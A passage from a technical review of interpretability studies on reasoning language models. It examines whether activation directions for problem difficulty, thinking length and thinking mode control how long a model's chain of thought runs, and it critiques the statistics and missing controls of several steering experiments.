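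If the model goes on to solve the decoy, the probe is right to predict the extra thinking. But the decoy doesn't change how much thinking the user's question needs, so an estimate of that should ignore it. On this reading, the probe predicts how much the model will write rather than how much thinking the question needs.

The probe may also just be responding to surface cues in the prompt. It learned from the activations what MATH problems look like, and a chat question with a puzzle attached probably resembles one more than the chat question alone does. Sheng and colleagues don't report how long the models thought about the altered questions, so the result can't show whether the probe predicted which decoys would lengthen thinking the most.

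Better decoys would help to settle this. To test whether the probe responds to prompt length, one could replace the puzzle with an equally long passage that contains nothing to solve. Another decoy could be a puzzle that looks hard but has an immediate answer, such as 1 raised to a huge power. A third option is to keep the hard puzzle and tell the model to skip it. If the model then wrote a short chain but the probe still predicted a long one, the probe would be responding to the puzzle's appearance. If the prediction also fell, the activations would contain something closer to a plan for the chain's length.

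### When a surface cue is good evidence

One can reasonably object to the contrast between true difficulty and surface cues. Before a model has solved a problem, it can estimate the difficulty only from features of the question, so every advance estimate uses cues. A good estimate is therefore one that uses reliable cues.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions are hard, and that olympiad phrasing appears in 70% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones. Of the 220 questions with this phrasing, 140 are hard, or 64%. Of the other 780, only 60 are hard, or 8%. A model that thinks for a long time when it sees the phrasing, and briefly otherwise, chooses the right thinking length on 860 of the 1,000 questions without understanding the mathematics. If training rewarded both accuracy and brevity, it would favour such a rule.

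The rule fails when the cue no longer predicts difficulty. If someone rewrites all 800 easy questions in olympiad style, only 15% of the questions with that phrasing are hard, and the model wastes effort on the rest. This may have happened to the maze solver, whose habits worked on the mazes it learned from but failed on others.

Some cues are more reliable because they add to the work a problem requires. A carry adds a step to an addition, and an extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in a Tower of Hanoi. Rewording the question can't remove these cues without changing the problem. The longer chains that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for sums with a carry are therefore better evidence that a model responds to real work than longer chains on olympiad problems are.

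In Davidson's content moderation experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of its reasoning mentioned replies and like counts more often when two posts contained the same slur. The repeated slur was a visible cue, but it also removed the easiest way to choose between the posts, and the model used at least some of its extra thinking to consider the remaining information.

On broad collections of problems, the cues that models respond to seem to track difficulty well. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several cognitive skills, reports that the average number of tokens grows roughly exponentially with a question's calibrated difficulty in essentially all the models it covers. The count includes the question's tokens, so longer questions contribute something to the trend. But question length alone is unlikely to produce exponential growth, so thinking length is probably related to difficulty on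 benchmark questions.

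## Does editing the difficulty direction change thinking length?

Steering along the difficulty direction changes output length in several open models from 2024 and 2025. Pushing activations towards "hard" usually makes the output longer, and pushing them towards "easy" makes it shorter. In these experiments, the steering continues throughout generation, so the results don't show that a difficulty estimate made at the prompt normally determines output length.

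### Steering with the five levels of MATH

Sheng and colleagues built their direction from activations at the start-of-thinking token. If $m_i$ is the average activation for level $i$ of MATH at some layer, the direction at that layer is

$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=2}^{5}(m_i - m_1) = \frac{m_2 + m_3 + m_4 + m_5}{4} - m_1$$

$r$ runs from the average of the easiest problems to the average of the four harder levels. They added $\lambda r$ to the activations for nine values of $\lambda$ from −0.2 to 0.2. For each value, they measured thinking length, answer length and accuracy, again averaging over eight attempts per question.

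On three sets of mathematics problems, negative values of $\lambda$ shortened the chain of thought and positive values lengthened it. The final answer stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the direction controls thinking in particular. For example, when given the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the R1-distilled 32B model wrote 2,253 tokens without steering and a short paragraph with steering, and answered −50 both times.

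They also tried the direction outside mathematics, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a task in which the model predicts a short program's output. The table gives average thinking length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task and model | $\lambda = -0.2$ | $-0.1$ | $0$ | $0.1$ | $0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
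| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 3,910 (23.2%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| GPQA, QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,368 (59.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |
| Program output, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,972 (26.3%) | 3,113 (18.3%) | 4,682 (8.7%) | 7,121 (2.3%) | 10,482 (0.8%) |
| Program output, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 281 (61.9%) | 678 (72.7%) | 1,626 (79.2%) | 2,943 (74.6%) | 4,688 (80.9%) |
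| Program output, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 231 (52.1%) | 502 (58.5%) | 1,202 (79.5%) | 2,318 (90.0%) | 3,466 (86.0%) |

A vector from mathematics prompts therefore changes thinking length on science questions and code, often by a lot. The main exception is the 14B model on GPQA, where steering in either direction shortens its thinking. On code, steering this model towards "hard" also shortened its thinking, from an average of 7,299 tokens without steering to 6,494 at $\lambda = 0.2$.

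The accuracy figures at $\lambda = -0.2$ are suspicious. GPQA questions normally come with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that only thought less should score no lower than that, but the 7B model scored 5.7%. Many of its outputs probably contained no usable answer, which would mean strong negative steering damages the output as well as shortening it.

Results for an R1-distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters support this. It was much more sensitive to steering, so Sheng and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ ten times smaller. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary school students, the largest negative push shortened its thinking by only 6%, from 11,050 to 10,366 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 26.7%. A 6% cut in thinking is unlikely to explain the loss of nearly a third of its correct answers, so the push probably harmed the model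 in some other way.

The steered output also differs in style. The unsteered chain about the alternating sum opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", and the steered one opens with "First, I observe". Sheng and colleagues report how steering changed the scores of four words typical of long chains of thought. At $\lambda = -0.2$, the score for "Alright" fell by 0.20, while the score for "Wait" never changed by more than a millionth. They see these shifts as evidence that the control isn't superficial, but only the change for "Alright" is large enough to matter, and "Alright" is mostly an opening word. Part of the effect on thinking length may come from pushing the model into a terser style in its first sentence.

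### Does longer thinking make the models more accurate?

Sheng and colleagues report that a moderate positive push improves accuracy in mathematics. The largest gains are on AIME 2024.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.33% | 29.58% | 1.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.42% | 55.00% | 4.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61.25% | 67.08% | 5.83 |
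| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.75% | 67.50% | 3.75 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.42% | 66.67% | 1.25 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. With eight attempts at each, a score rests on 240 attempts, and the 7B model's gain is 132 correct attempts instead of 121. To see how much of that could be luck, suppose that the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then 1/6, and the standard error of one score is

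$$\sqrt{\frac{1/6}{240}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a gain of 4.58 is well within the range of chance.

The choice of $\lambda$ may also inflate the steered scores. Sheng and colleagues tested four positive strengths and don't explain how they picked the one behind each score. If steering had no effect on accuracy and they kept the best of the four results, that score would exceed the true one by about one standard error on average, or 2.7 points. The five gains on AIME average 3.3 points. The gains on 500 MATH problems are less noisy because the set is larger, but they are only 0.13 to 0.62 points.

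Across the three mathematics sets, steering raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. This is only slightly better than selection alone would produce, because the best of four steering strengths with no real effect would still beat the baseline in about 12 of 15 comparisons. The tie looks like a scoring problem, since QwQ-32B got exactly 31.25% on a set of olympiad problems with and without steering, while the much weaker 7B model got 58%.

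Choosing the steering strength on one set of problems and testing it on another removes this bias. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) did this for directions related to whether a model's reasoning is correct, using 16 validation problems to choose strengths and 256 others to test them. The effects on length and correctness varied between methods and parts of the model, with no consistent benefit.

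One gain is too large to explain this way. On the program output task, the 32B model scored 79.5% unsteered, 93.6% at $\lambda = 0.15$, and 86.0% at 0.2. The unsteered model thought for only about 1,200 tokens on these questions, so it may have been stopping too early. The 14B model barely improved on the same task, from 91.0% unsteered to 91.5% at best.

### How hard the push is and where it acts

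A strength of 0.2 sounds like a small nudge, a fifth of the way from the easy average to the hard one. But Sheng and colleagues add the vector at every layer, and each layer passes most of what it receives on to the next, so the additions pile up. The 7B model has 28 layers. If $r$ were the same at every layer and the layers passed the shift on unchanged, the activations would have moved by

$$28 \times 0.2\, r = 5.6\, r$$

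at the last layer. That is more than five times the natural distance between easy and hard problems. In the real model $r$ varies between layers and each layer transforms its input, so the true figure will be different, but it could still be far above 0.2. A push of that size may take the activations well outside the range that any ordinary prompt produces, which would help explain the broken answers at $\lambda = -0.2$.

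The vector also acts at every token, from the question to the end of the answer. Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raises the score of the end-of-thinking token, which alone could shorten chains without changing any difficulty estimate. If a model has a one-in-5,000 chance of ending its thinking at each token, doubling that chance cuts the average chain from 5,000 tokens to 2,500, even if steering begins after the prompt. The constant answer length is consistent with this explanation, because the end-of-thinking token plays no role once the answer has started.

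Directions with no obvious connection to a problem's difficulty can have similar effects. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds a direction by contrasting fast and slow thinking, then adds it at every token of the response. Pushing towards slow thinking lengthens the response and raises accuracy, much as Sheng and colleagues found.

Steering can also lengthen thinking when it starts partway through the chain. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steers along a confidence direction, starting at points where the model has just proposed an answer. Lowering confidence in the middle of the chain added 2,511 tokens on average to what the model went on to write, and lowering it at the last proposed answer added 370. These figures use the best steering strength for each model, but the control for random variation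 was four unsteered continuations.

### Four vectors with a shared starting point

Sheng and colleagues offer two further arguments that the direction is the model's own mechanism for setting thinking length. One is that the four vectors from level 1 to levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 point in almost exactly the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).

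Zero is the wrong baseline for this comparison, because all four vectors subtract the same level 1 average. Suppose the five averages had nothing to do with difficulty and each was a common centre plus its own random vector $e_i$ of squared length $s^2$. Independent random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so the products between different $e$'s are close to zero, and

$$\cos(r_i, r_j) = \frac{(e_i - e_1)\cdot(e_j - e_1)}{|e_i - e_1|\,|e_j - e_1|} \approx \frac{s^2}{2s^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

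Five meaningless group averages would therefore give cosines near 0.5. This baseline is higher if level 1 has fewer problems than the other levels, because its average is then noisier and that noise appears in all four vectors. If level 1 has a quarter as many problems as each other level, the random part of its average has four times the squared length of theirs, and the expected cosine is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$.

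A cosine of 0.99 is well above either figure, so noise can't account for it. But 0.99 comes from the layer where the similarity was highest. The Qwen models' averages across layers were above 0.9. For the Llama model, the level 5 vector had cosines of 0.90 to 0.94 with the other three at the layer shown.

High cosines could also arise if level 1 were simply far from all the other levels. Suppose level 1 averages $(0, 0)$, level 3 averages $(10, 0.5)$ and level 5 averages $(10, -0.5)$. The vectors from level 1 to the other two have a cosine of 0.995, even though level 5 is no further along the shared direction than level 3. But in Sheng and colleagues' data, the vectors grew longer with each level, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking. Since they also pointed the same way, the averages do lie in order along a line.

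A cleaner test would compare the step from level 2 to level 3 with the step from level 4 to level 5. These steps have no level in common, so unrelated groups would give a cosine near 0, and a high cosine would need no adjustment. Even then, anything else that changes steadily from level to level, such as the mix of subjects or the length of the question, could put the average activations on the same line. The test also wouldn't show that position on that line affects how long the model thinks.

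### What the length probe adds

The other argument is that the length probe gave a positive prediction for the steering vector in most cases. Sheng and colleagues wrongly included a constant in this calculation. Without it, the result follows almost automatically from the probe's accuracy.

The probe is linear, so its prediction for an average activation is the average of its predictions. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the average predicted length for level $i$, then

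$$w \cdot r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=2}^{5}(w \cdot m_i - w \cdot m_1) = \frac{\hat{y}_2 + \hat{y}_3 + \hat{y}_4 + \hat{y}_5}{4} - \hat{y}_1$$

$r$ is the probe's average prediction for the harder levels minus its average prediction for level 1, so it is positive when the probe predicts more thinking for harder problems. In the invented example, where the levels average 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, an accurate probe would give $r = 3{,}500 - 1{,}000 = 2{,}500$ tokens and $0.2r = 500$ tokens.

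Any probe that works on MATH will give a positive output, because the models think longer on the higher difficulty levels. The output would be positive even if the model never used the direction, so it adds no evidence beyond the probe's correlation.

Sheng and colleagues also observe that the predicted changes align well with the changes that steering caused. We would expect the signs to agree for any direction that points towards longer thinking. But there is no particular reason for the sizes to agree, because the probe reads one layer at one token, while steering acts on all layers and all tokens and its effects accumulate. Agreement in size would be a coincidence unless someone showed why the accumulated effect should equal the effect of a single edit.

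### Steering towards "easy" to get better answers

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a model along a difficulty direction, but found the opposite effect on accuracy. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open mathematics model from 2024. It isn't a reasoning model, so length here means the length of its whole response. They trained a linear probe on the students' results for AMC problems and used its weights as the direction. They then varied the steering strength from −3 to 3 and measured accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

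As Sheng and colleagues found, pushing towards "hard" made responses longer and pushing towards "easy" made them shorter. But pushing towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most of all at a strength of −3. Pushing towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that a strength of 1 raised it on hard ones.

Their main example of the failure asks for all possible lengths of a list of positive numbers whose sum is 96, whose squares sum to 144 and whose cubes sum to 216. These totals are only possible if every number is 1.5, so the list has 64 entries. Both without steering and at +3, the model repeated one meaningless word fragment until it reached the length limit. At −3 it proposed solving the problem with a few lines of Python and answered 64.

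Steering away from "hard" therefore helped partly by breaking loops. The unsteered model solved about 65% of the MATH problems, so it can't have been looping on most of them, but loops would explain many of the failures that steering could fix. Lugoloobi and Russell also found that the model wrote more Python when they steered it towards "easy". The direction apparently affects how the model approaches a problem, which could improve accuracy without changing its estimate of difficulty.

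The two studies agree about length. They disagree about accuracy because extra tokens are worth different amounts to different models. An attempt succeeds only if the model finishes and the answer is right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{finishes}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finishes})$$

Suppose a model finishes 95% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right, for 76% overall. Longer thinking might give it more chances to catch mistakes, so that it finishes 93% and gets 85% of those right, for 79% overall. Now suppose another model often loops, finishing 60% of its attempts and getting 70% of those right, for 42% overall. If a push towards "easy" lets it finish 85%, its overall accuracy rises to 55% even if it gets only 65% of those right.

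Sheng and colleagues' results show the same reversal. On the program output task, their 1.5B model scored 8.7% without steering, 26.3% when they cut its thinking by more than half, and 0.8% when they more than doubled it. They explain that the model forgets the original instruction in overlong responses and sometimes reaches the length limit. Steering the 32B model towards longer thinking on the same task raised its accuracy substantially. The same steering can therefore raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, depending on whether each was stopping too early or thinking for too long.

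For the same reason, a gain in accuracy isn't evidence that steering corrected a wrong difficulty estimate. Sheng and colleagues also shortened thinking on easy questions without losing accuracy. This would happen if the model had overestimated the questions' difficulty, but also if it habitually rechecked finished answers.

### An intervention with no effect

In 2026, Gjølbye and colleagues ran the strictest comparison so far and found no effect. They steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along a difficulty direction while it worked on programming problems, and compared this with steering along a random direction of the same size and a direction perpendicular to the difficulty direction. They tested nine strengths, from −3 to 3 standard deviations of the activations along the difficulty direction.

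They mainly studied the shape of the path that activations trace during the chain of thought, which is straighter on harder programming problems after correcting for length. Steering along any of the three directions produced no systematic change in that relationship, and thinking length changed by no more than about 5% at every strength. By comparison, Sheng and colleagues shortened the same model's thinking on GPQA by 85% at their strongest setting.

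At zero strength no vector is added, so the three runs should be interchangeable, yet they averaged 39,279, 40,531 and 38,894 tokens. A 4% difference between directions is therefore within the noise in this experiment. An effect as large as the one Sheng and colleagues report would still have been obvious.

Yet the two results don't contradict each other, because the interventions differ in four ways:

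- Before fitting the direction, Gjølbye and colleagues removed everything that the length of the chain could linearly predict, from both the activations and the difficulty scores. What remains is the part of difficulty that doesn't go with length, so it would be surprising if it changed length much.
- They took the direction from whichever layer and position in the chain of thought gave the best probe, and not from the prompt.
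- They added the vector at a single layer, and only to thinking tokens, so the push couldn't build up over 28 layers.
- They used the weights of a probe as the direction, while Sheng and colleagues used a difference in means.

A direction that is good for reading difficulty from a model's activations can be poor for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries, $(d + n, n)$, where $d$ is difficulty and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best linear probe has weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves exactly $d$. But harder problems move the activations along $(1, 0)$, so steering along $(1, -1)$ would also change the second entry, which difficulty doesn't affect. A null result with probe weights is therefore weak evidence about what steering with a difference in means would do. Lugoloobi and Russell did get an effect with probe weights, so such directions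 don't always fail.

Gjølbye and colleagues give a limit of 32,768 tokens for each response, but the average thinking lengths in the steering experiment are all between 38,000 and 41,000. Either this experiment had a different limit or the lengths aren't measured in tokens. If the model was close to some limit on most attempts, steering could have shortened its thinking but had little room to lengthen it.

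They also ran tests that removed the difficulty direction altogether. On programming problems, erasing three directions lowered the probe's $R^2$ from 0.215 to 0.012, while the link between difficulty and path shape barely changed (0.4829 before, 0.4828 after). But they erased the directions from recorded activations after the model had finished writing, so the model never had to work without them. Moreover, the activations have 3,584 entries, so removing any three directions would hardly change the shape of the path. These tests show that the difficulty direction doesn't account for the path's shape, but they can't show whether the model needs it.

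### Controls for a convincing test

None of the three steering studies has all the controls needed to interpret its results.

| Control | Sheng and colleagues | Lugoloobi and Russell | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal size | No | No | Yes |
| Edits to the prompt only | No | No | No |
| Count of looping outputs | No | Example only | No |
| Clear change in length | Yes | Yes | No |

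Steering with random vectors tests whether any large enough change to the activations would also change thinking length. This is plausible at the strengths Sheng and colleagues used, especially since steering along a direction for tool use has also lengthened chains of thought. However, random vectors may be a weak control, because most random directions correspond to little that a model represents. A stronger control would be the difference in mean activations between two groups of equally difficult problems, such as geometry and algebra problems, scaled to the same size and added at the same layers. If that also changed thinking length by thousands of tokens, the effect would have little to do with difficulty.

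Counting loops matters because a looping model produces longer output without doing more useful thinking. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) includes this check for steering models towards or away from the state they reach at the end of their reasoning. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of outputs looped and length changed smoothly. Above about 0.8, the extra length no longer reflected meaningful computation. Sheng and colleagues sampled with some randomness to prevent endless repetition, but they don't report how many outputs looped at each strength, so part of the lengthening at $\lambda = 0.2$ could come from looping. QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 60.2% to 55.9% between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $0.2$, which is a reason to check.

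The missing control that bears most directly on advance estimates is an edit to the prompt alone. Researchers could set every prompt to the same value along the difficulty direction and then let the model write with no further interference. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $c$ is the chosen value, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r} - c)\,\hat{r}$$

If the easy average is $(2, 2)$, the hard average is $(5, 3)$ and $c$ is halfway between them, the edit moves both averages to $(3.5, 2.5)$ and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. The edit would have to cover every token in the prompt, since later tokens can attend to any of them.

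The result would show how much of the gap in thinking length between easy and hard problems the direction accounts for. Suppose a model normally thinks for 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 5,000 on hard ones, and for 1,400 and 4,600 after the edit. The gap has shrunk from 4,000 tokens to 3,200, so the direction at the prompt accounts for a fifth of it. The rest would have to come from other information in the prompt or from what happens once the model starts writing.

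## Are difficulty, thinking length and thinking effort separate directions?

Steering towards "hard" changes thinking length, but so does steering along directions with no stated connection to difficulty. Researchers have built such directions by comparing long chains of thought with short ones, and thinking with answering directly. If all of these directions coincide, a reasoning model may have a single internal representation of effort, which increases on hard problems. If they differ, a model could represent a problem as hard and still think briefly.

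Each direction comes from comparing two groups of activations, and each comparison mixes in something different.

| Groups compared | Where the activations come from | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and easy problems | End of the prompt | Subject, wording, question length |
| Long and short chains of thought | Tokens within the chain | Difficulty, writing style, position in the chain |
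| Slow and fast chains for the same problem | Early in the chain | Opening words, writing style |
| Requests for reasoning and for a direct answer | End of the prompt or start of the output | Wording of the request |
| High and low effort settings | End of the prompt | The word that names the setting |

These extra differences can make two unrelated directions look alike. Suppose activations have two entries, one that rises with difficulty and one that rises with how deliberately the model writes. Harder problems shift the activations by $(1, 0)$. If the long chains in a sample are 3 units more deliberate and also come from problems that are 2 units harder, the length direction is $(2, 3)$. Its cosine similarity with the difficulty direction is

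$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.55$$

even though this model keeps the two quantities apart. Long and short chains for the same problems would give $(0, 3)$ and a cosine of 0.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* uses this kind of pairing. For problems from the MATH training set, the researchers sampled a fast and a slow chain and took the activations at the last token of each chain's opening part. They subtracted slow from fast in half of the pairs and fast from slow in the other half, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. The reversal matters because principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average, which would remove most of what the differences share if they all pointed the same way.

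Pairing cancels differences in subject and difficulty but not in style. In the same study, the 100 shortest chains that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote on 500 MATH problems mostly began with "To" or "First", and the 100 longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the chain to begin with "To" made the average response 5.4 times shorter for the 7B model and 3.3 times shorter for the 32B model. The models kept 60% and 68% of their accuracy, respectively. One word can therefore change the length several-fold on the same problem. The difficulty direction of Sheng and colleagues also changed how chains began, so it may overlap with a fast-slow direction, at least in its effect on opening style.

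*Learning to Ponder* (2025) also contrasts deliberate and direct reasoning on each problem, then scales the average difference to length 1. This makes steering strengths comparable across layers but discards the size of the difference. That size can be informative, since the vectors of Sheng and colleagues get longer with each difficulty level while pointing in almost the same direction.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a much cruder extraction method, building a direction from a long and a short version of the reasoning for one example. Adding it to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K made thinking length rise or fall with the steering strength, and they report that accuracy held up. With only one example, averaging can't remove that question's content or the wording of the two texts, so the vector must contain both. Evidently, a vector can change thinking length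 even if it also represents other things.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests checking how well the individual difference vectors agree. If they point in many directions, their average doesn't represent any single property.

### ThinkEdit's length direction

*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) is the most detailed study of a length direction. It reports that R1-distilled models sometimes think very briefly and then get simple problems wrong. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy was about 20% lower for overly short chains. Hassid and colleagues found the seemingly opposite result that the shortest of 20 attempts is usually more accurate than a random one, but they compared attempts at the same competition problem, and even the shortest attempts averaged thousands of tokens. Sun and colleagues pooled different problems, and some of their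 chains had fewer than 100 tokens.

They ran each model on 1,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the chains longer than 1,000 tokens and those shorter than 100. They fed each problem and its chain back into the model, averaged the activations over the tokens of the chain, then averaged over problems and subtracted:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{long}} - \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{short}}$$

Each layer $\ell$ adds to the activations twice, first through its attention heads and then through a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Sun and colleagues computed one direction after the attention step and another after the MLP.

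The two groups contain different problems, and those in the long group are probably harder. Most tokens in a long chain also come after the hundredth token, which no short chain reaches. The vector may therefore partly represent how far into the chain a token is.

They steered three R1-distilled models by adding $\alpha v_\ell$ at every layer, with $\alpha$ between −0.08 and 0.08. They tested 200 GSM8K problems and 140 level 5 MATH problems, 20 from each subject. On GSM8K, positive values lengthened the chains in all three models. Accuracy rose by about 10% for Llama-8B and improved for Qwen-14B, but fell by about 10% for Qwen-1.5B. On MATH, negative values shortened the chains and lowered accuracy, while positive values lengthened them without reliably improving accuracy.

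They also steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, using the MLP direction at full strength ($\alpha = \pm 1$). Steering the middle layers changed length and accuracy the most.

One example suggests that steering toward "short" thinking can move work from the chain of thought to the final answer instead of removing it. A GSM8K problem describes a dance class of 20 students, of whom 20% take contemporary dance and 25% of the rest take jazz, and asks what percentage take hip-hop. With $\alpha = -0.04$, Llama-8B's chain of thought lists the steps needed without doing any arithmetic. The model then does the arithmetic in its final answer and correctly gives 60%. By contrast, steering along the difficulty direction of Sheng and colleagues left the answer length about the same.

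### Editing the heads behind short thinking

Sun and colleagues then looked for attention heads that push towards short thinking. For each head $h$, they averaged the vector $C^h$ that it adds to the activations during the short chains, then measured how far this average points against the length direction (with $\hat{v}_\ell$ as $v_\ell$ scaled to length 1):

$$s_h = -\,\bar{C}^h \cdot \hat{v}_\ell$$

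Few heads had high scores, and most of them were in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues selected the top 2%. However, they computed the score from only the short chains. A head that adds the same vector in long chains would score just as high, so a high score doesn't show that the head behaves differently when the model thinks briefly.

Each head has an output matrix $W$ that determines what it can add to the activations. The edit changes this matrix permanently:

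$$W \leftarrow W\left(I - \hat{v}_\ell \hat{v}_\ell^{\top}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. After the edit, the head can't add anything along the length direction. If $\hat{v}_\ell = (1, 0)$, a head that used to add $(-2, 1)$ now adds $(0, 1)$, and so does a head that used to add $(2, 1)$, a push towards long thinking. The edit therefore favours longer thinking only if the selected heads mostly push towards short thinking.

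The edit affects about 0.1% of a model's parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after it, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | GSM8K | Elementary maths, multiple choice | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.80 → 93.50 | 95.08 → 96.53 | 96.32 → 96.50 | 90.25 → 91.15 | 91.48 → 91.78 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.26 → 88.97 | 96.01 → 96.08 | 93.46 → 94.12 | 85.49 → 85.91 | 87.26 → 87.60 |
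| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.15 → 83.34 | 68.52 → 86.24 | 93.00 → 93.89 | 75.48 → 74.94 | 82.22 → 82.74 |

The average gain is 2.43 points, but almost half of the total comes from the smallest model on multiple-choice questions. Without that result, the average gain is about 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and gave an answer instead of choosing an option. The GSM8K gains are much larger than the variation between runs, while the level 5 changes are all under a point.

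Accuracy on the shortest 5% of responses rose by 5.44 points on average. Sun and colleagues ranked the responses again after the edit, so the shortest 5% covered different problems than before, which may explain part of the gain.

The edit changed thinking length surprisingly little. On GSM8K, the shortest 5% of chains grew from 73–79 tokens to 93–97. Over all responses, average thinking length rose by 3.5% for Qwen-14B and 3.6% for Llama-8B, and fell by 6.7% for Qwen-1.5B. Twenty more tokens may be enough to do the arithmetic in a school problem instead of only planning it. The edit may have worked by changing what the chains contain, in which case "length direction" is a misleading name. Sun and colleagues don't report the same edit on randomly chosen heads, which would show how much the result depends on which heads they selected.

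### A feature that starts step-by-step reasoning

Whether a model thinks and how long it thinks may be separate. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study whether a model thinks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing.

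The researchers gave models 1,000 GSM8K training problems, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once with a request for the answer alone. They listed the features whose activity at the first output token differed most between the two prompts, tested how steering each one affected the model, and kept those that helped. In the evaluation, they steered only at the first output token. Llama models needed one feature, Qwen3 models five and Gemma models ten.

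Qwen3-4B was instructed to respond in a single sentence with no reasoning, and the prompt included the model's switch for turning thinking off. Steering still made it reason in several steps. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 34.5% to 60.0%, close to the 61.1% it reached when asked to reason, and its average output grew from 32 to 141 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and its average output grew from 17 to 83 tokens.

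He and colleagues ran a further test on a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table gives accuracy, with average output length in tokens in brackets.

| Task | Asked to answer directly | Same request, steered | Asked to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8% (66) | 74.8% (651) | 77.4% (694) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.3% (105) | 41.4% (3,742) | 42.9% (3,573) |
| Logic puzzles | 41.6% (26) | 96.4% (294) | 98.4% (495) |

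In the main experiments, each model was steered with the same features and strength on every task. If that also holds here, the same brief push led to about 300 tokens on the logic puzzles and over 3,700 on the science questions, roughly as many as the model writes on those questions when asked to reason. In that case, the push started the thinking and something else set its length. This is the best evidence in these studies that thinking mode and thinking length are separate.

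The trigger seems to act through the first few words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering a single feature made "Let" the most probable first token, instead of numbers and symbols. Steering it at a later token had much less effect. The feature was also more active when the prompt included an instruction to reason, although the correlation was weak (0.14), and it didn't distinguish right from wrong answers.

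He and colleagues compared their features with the difference in means between the two kinds of request, taken at the last prompt token. The difference in means raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K to 68.4%, not far below the features, but left Qwen3-4B at 34.6%. They conclude that it mixes reasoning with formatting and wordiness. The comparison somewhat favored the features, because they selected those by testing their effects but only tuned the strength of the difference in means.

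In another experiment, they suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average output grew from 421 to 479 tokens. This would suggest that the features support good reasoning but don't control length, unless a token limit cut the answers short. When asked to reason about the GPQA questions, the model averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests a limit of about 512. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, many suppressed answers were probably cut off. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from truncation, and the true effect on length would be unknown.

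There may not even be a single thinking-mode direction. When He and colleagues repeated the search on other tasks, only about five of the 25 strongest candidates from GSM8K were also among the 25 strongest from GPQA, and four were among the 25 strongest from the logic puzzles.

### Where effort settings fit

Comparing effort settings is cleaner than comparing long and short chains, because the problem stays the same. For GPT-OSS, whose setting is a line in the prompt, one could subtract the activations at the last prompt token at low effort from those at high effort and average over problems. The result would contain the difference between the words "high" and "low". It might contain little about length if the problems are arithmetic, where the setting barely changes how much GPT-OSS writes. An effort direction should therefore be computed from problems where the setting does change how much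 the model writes.

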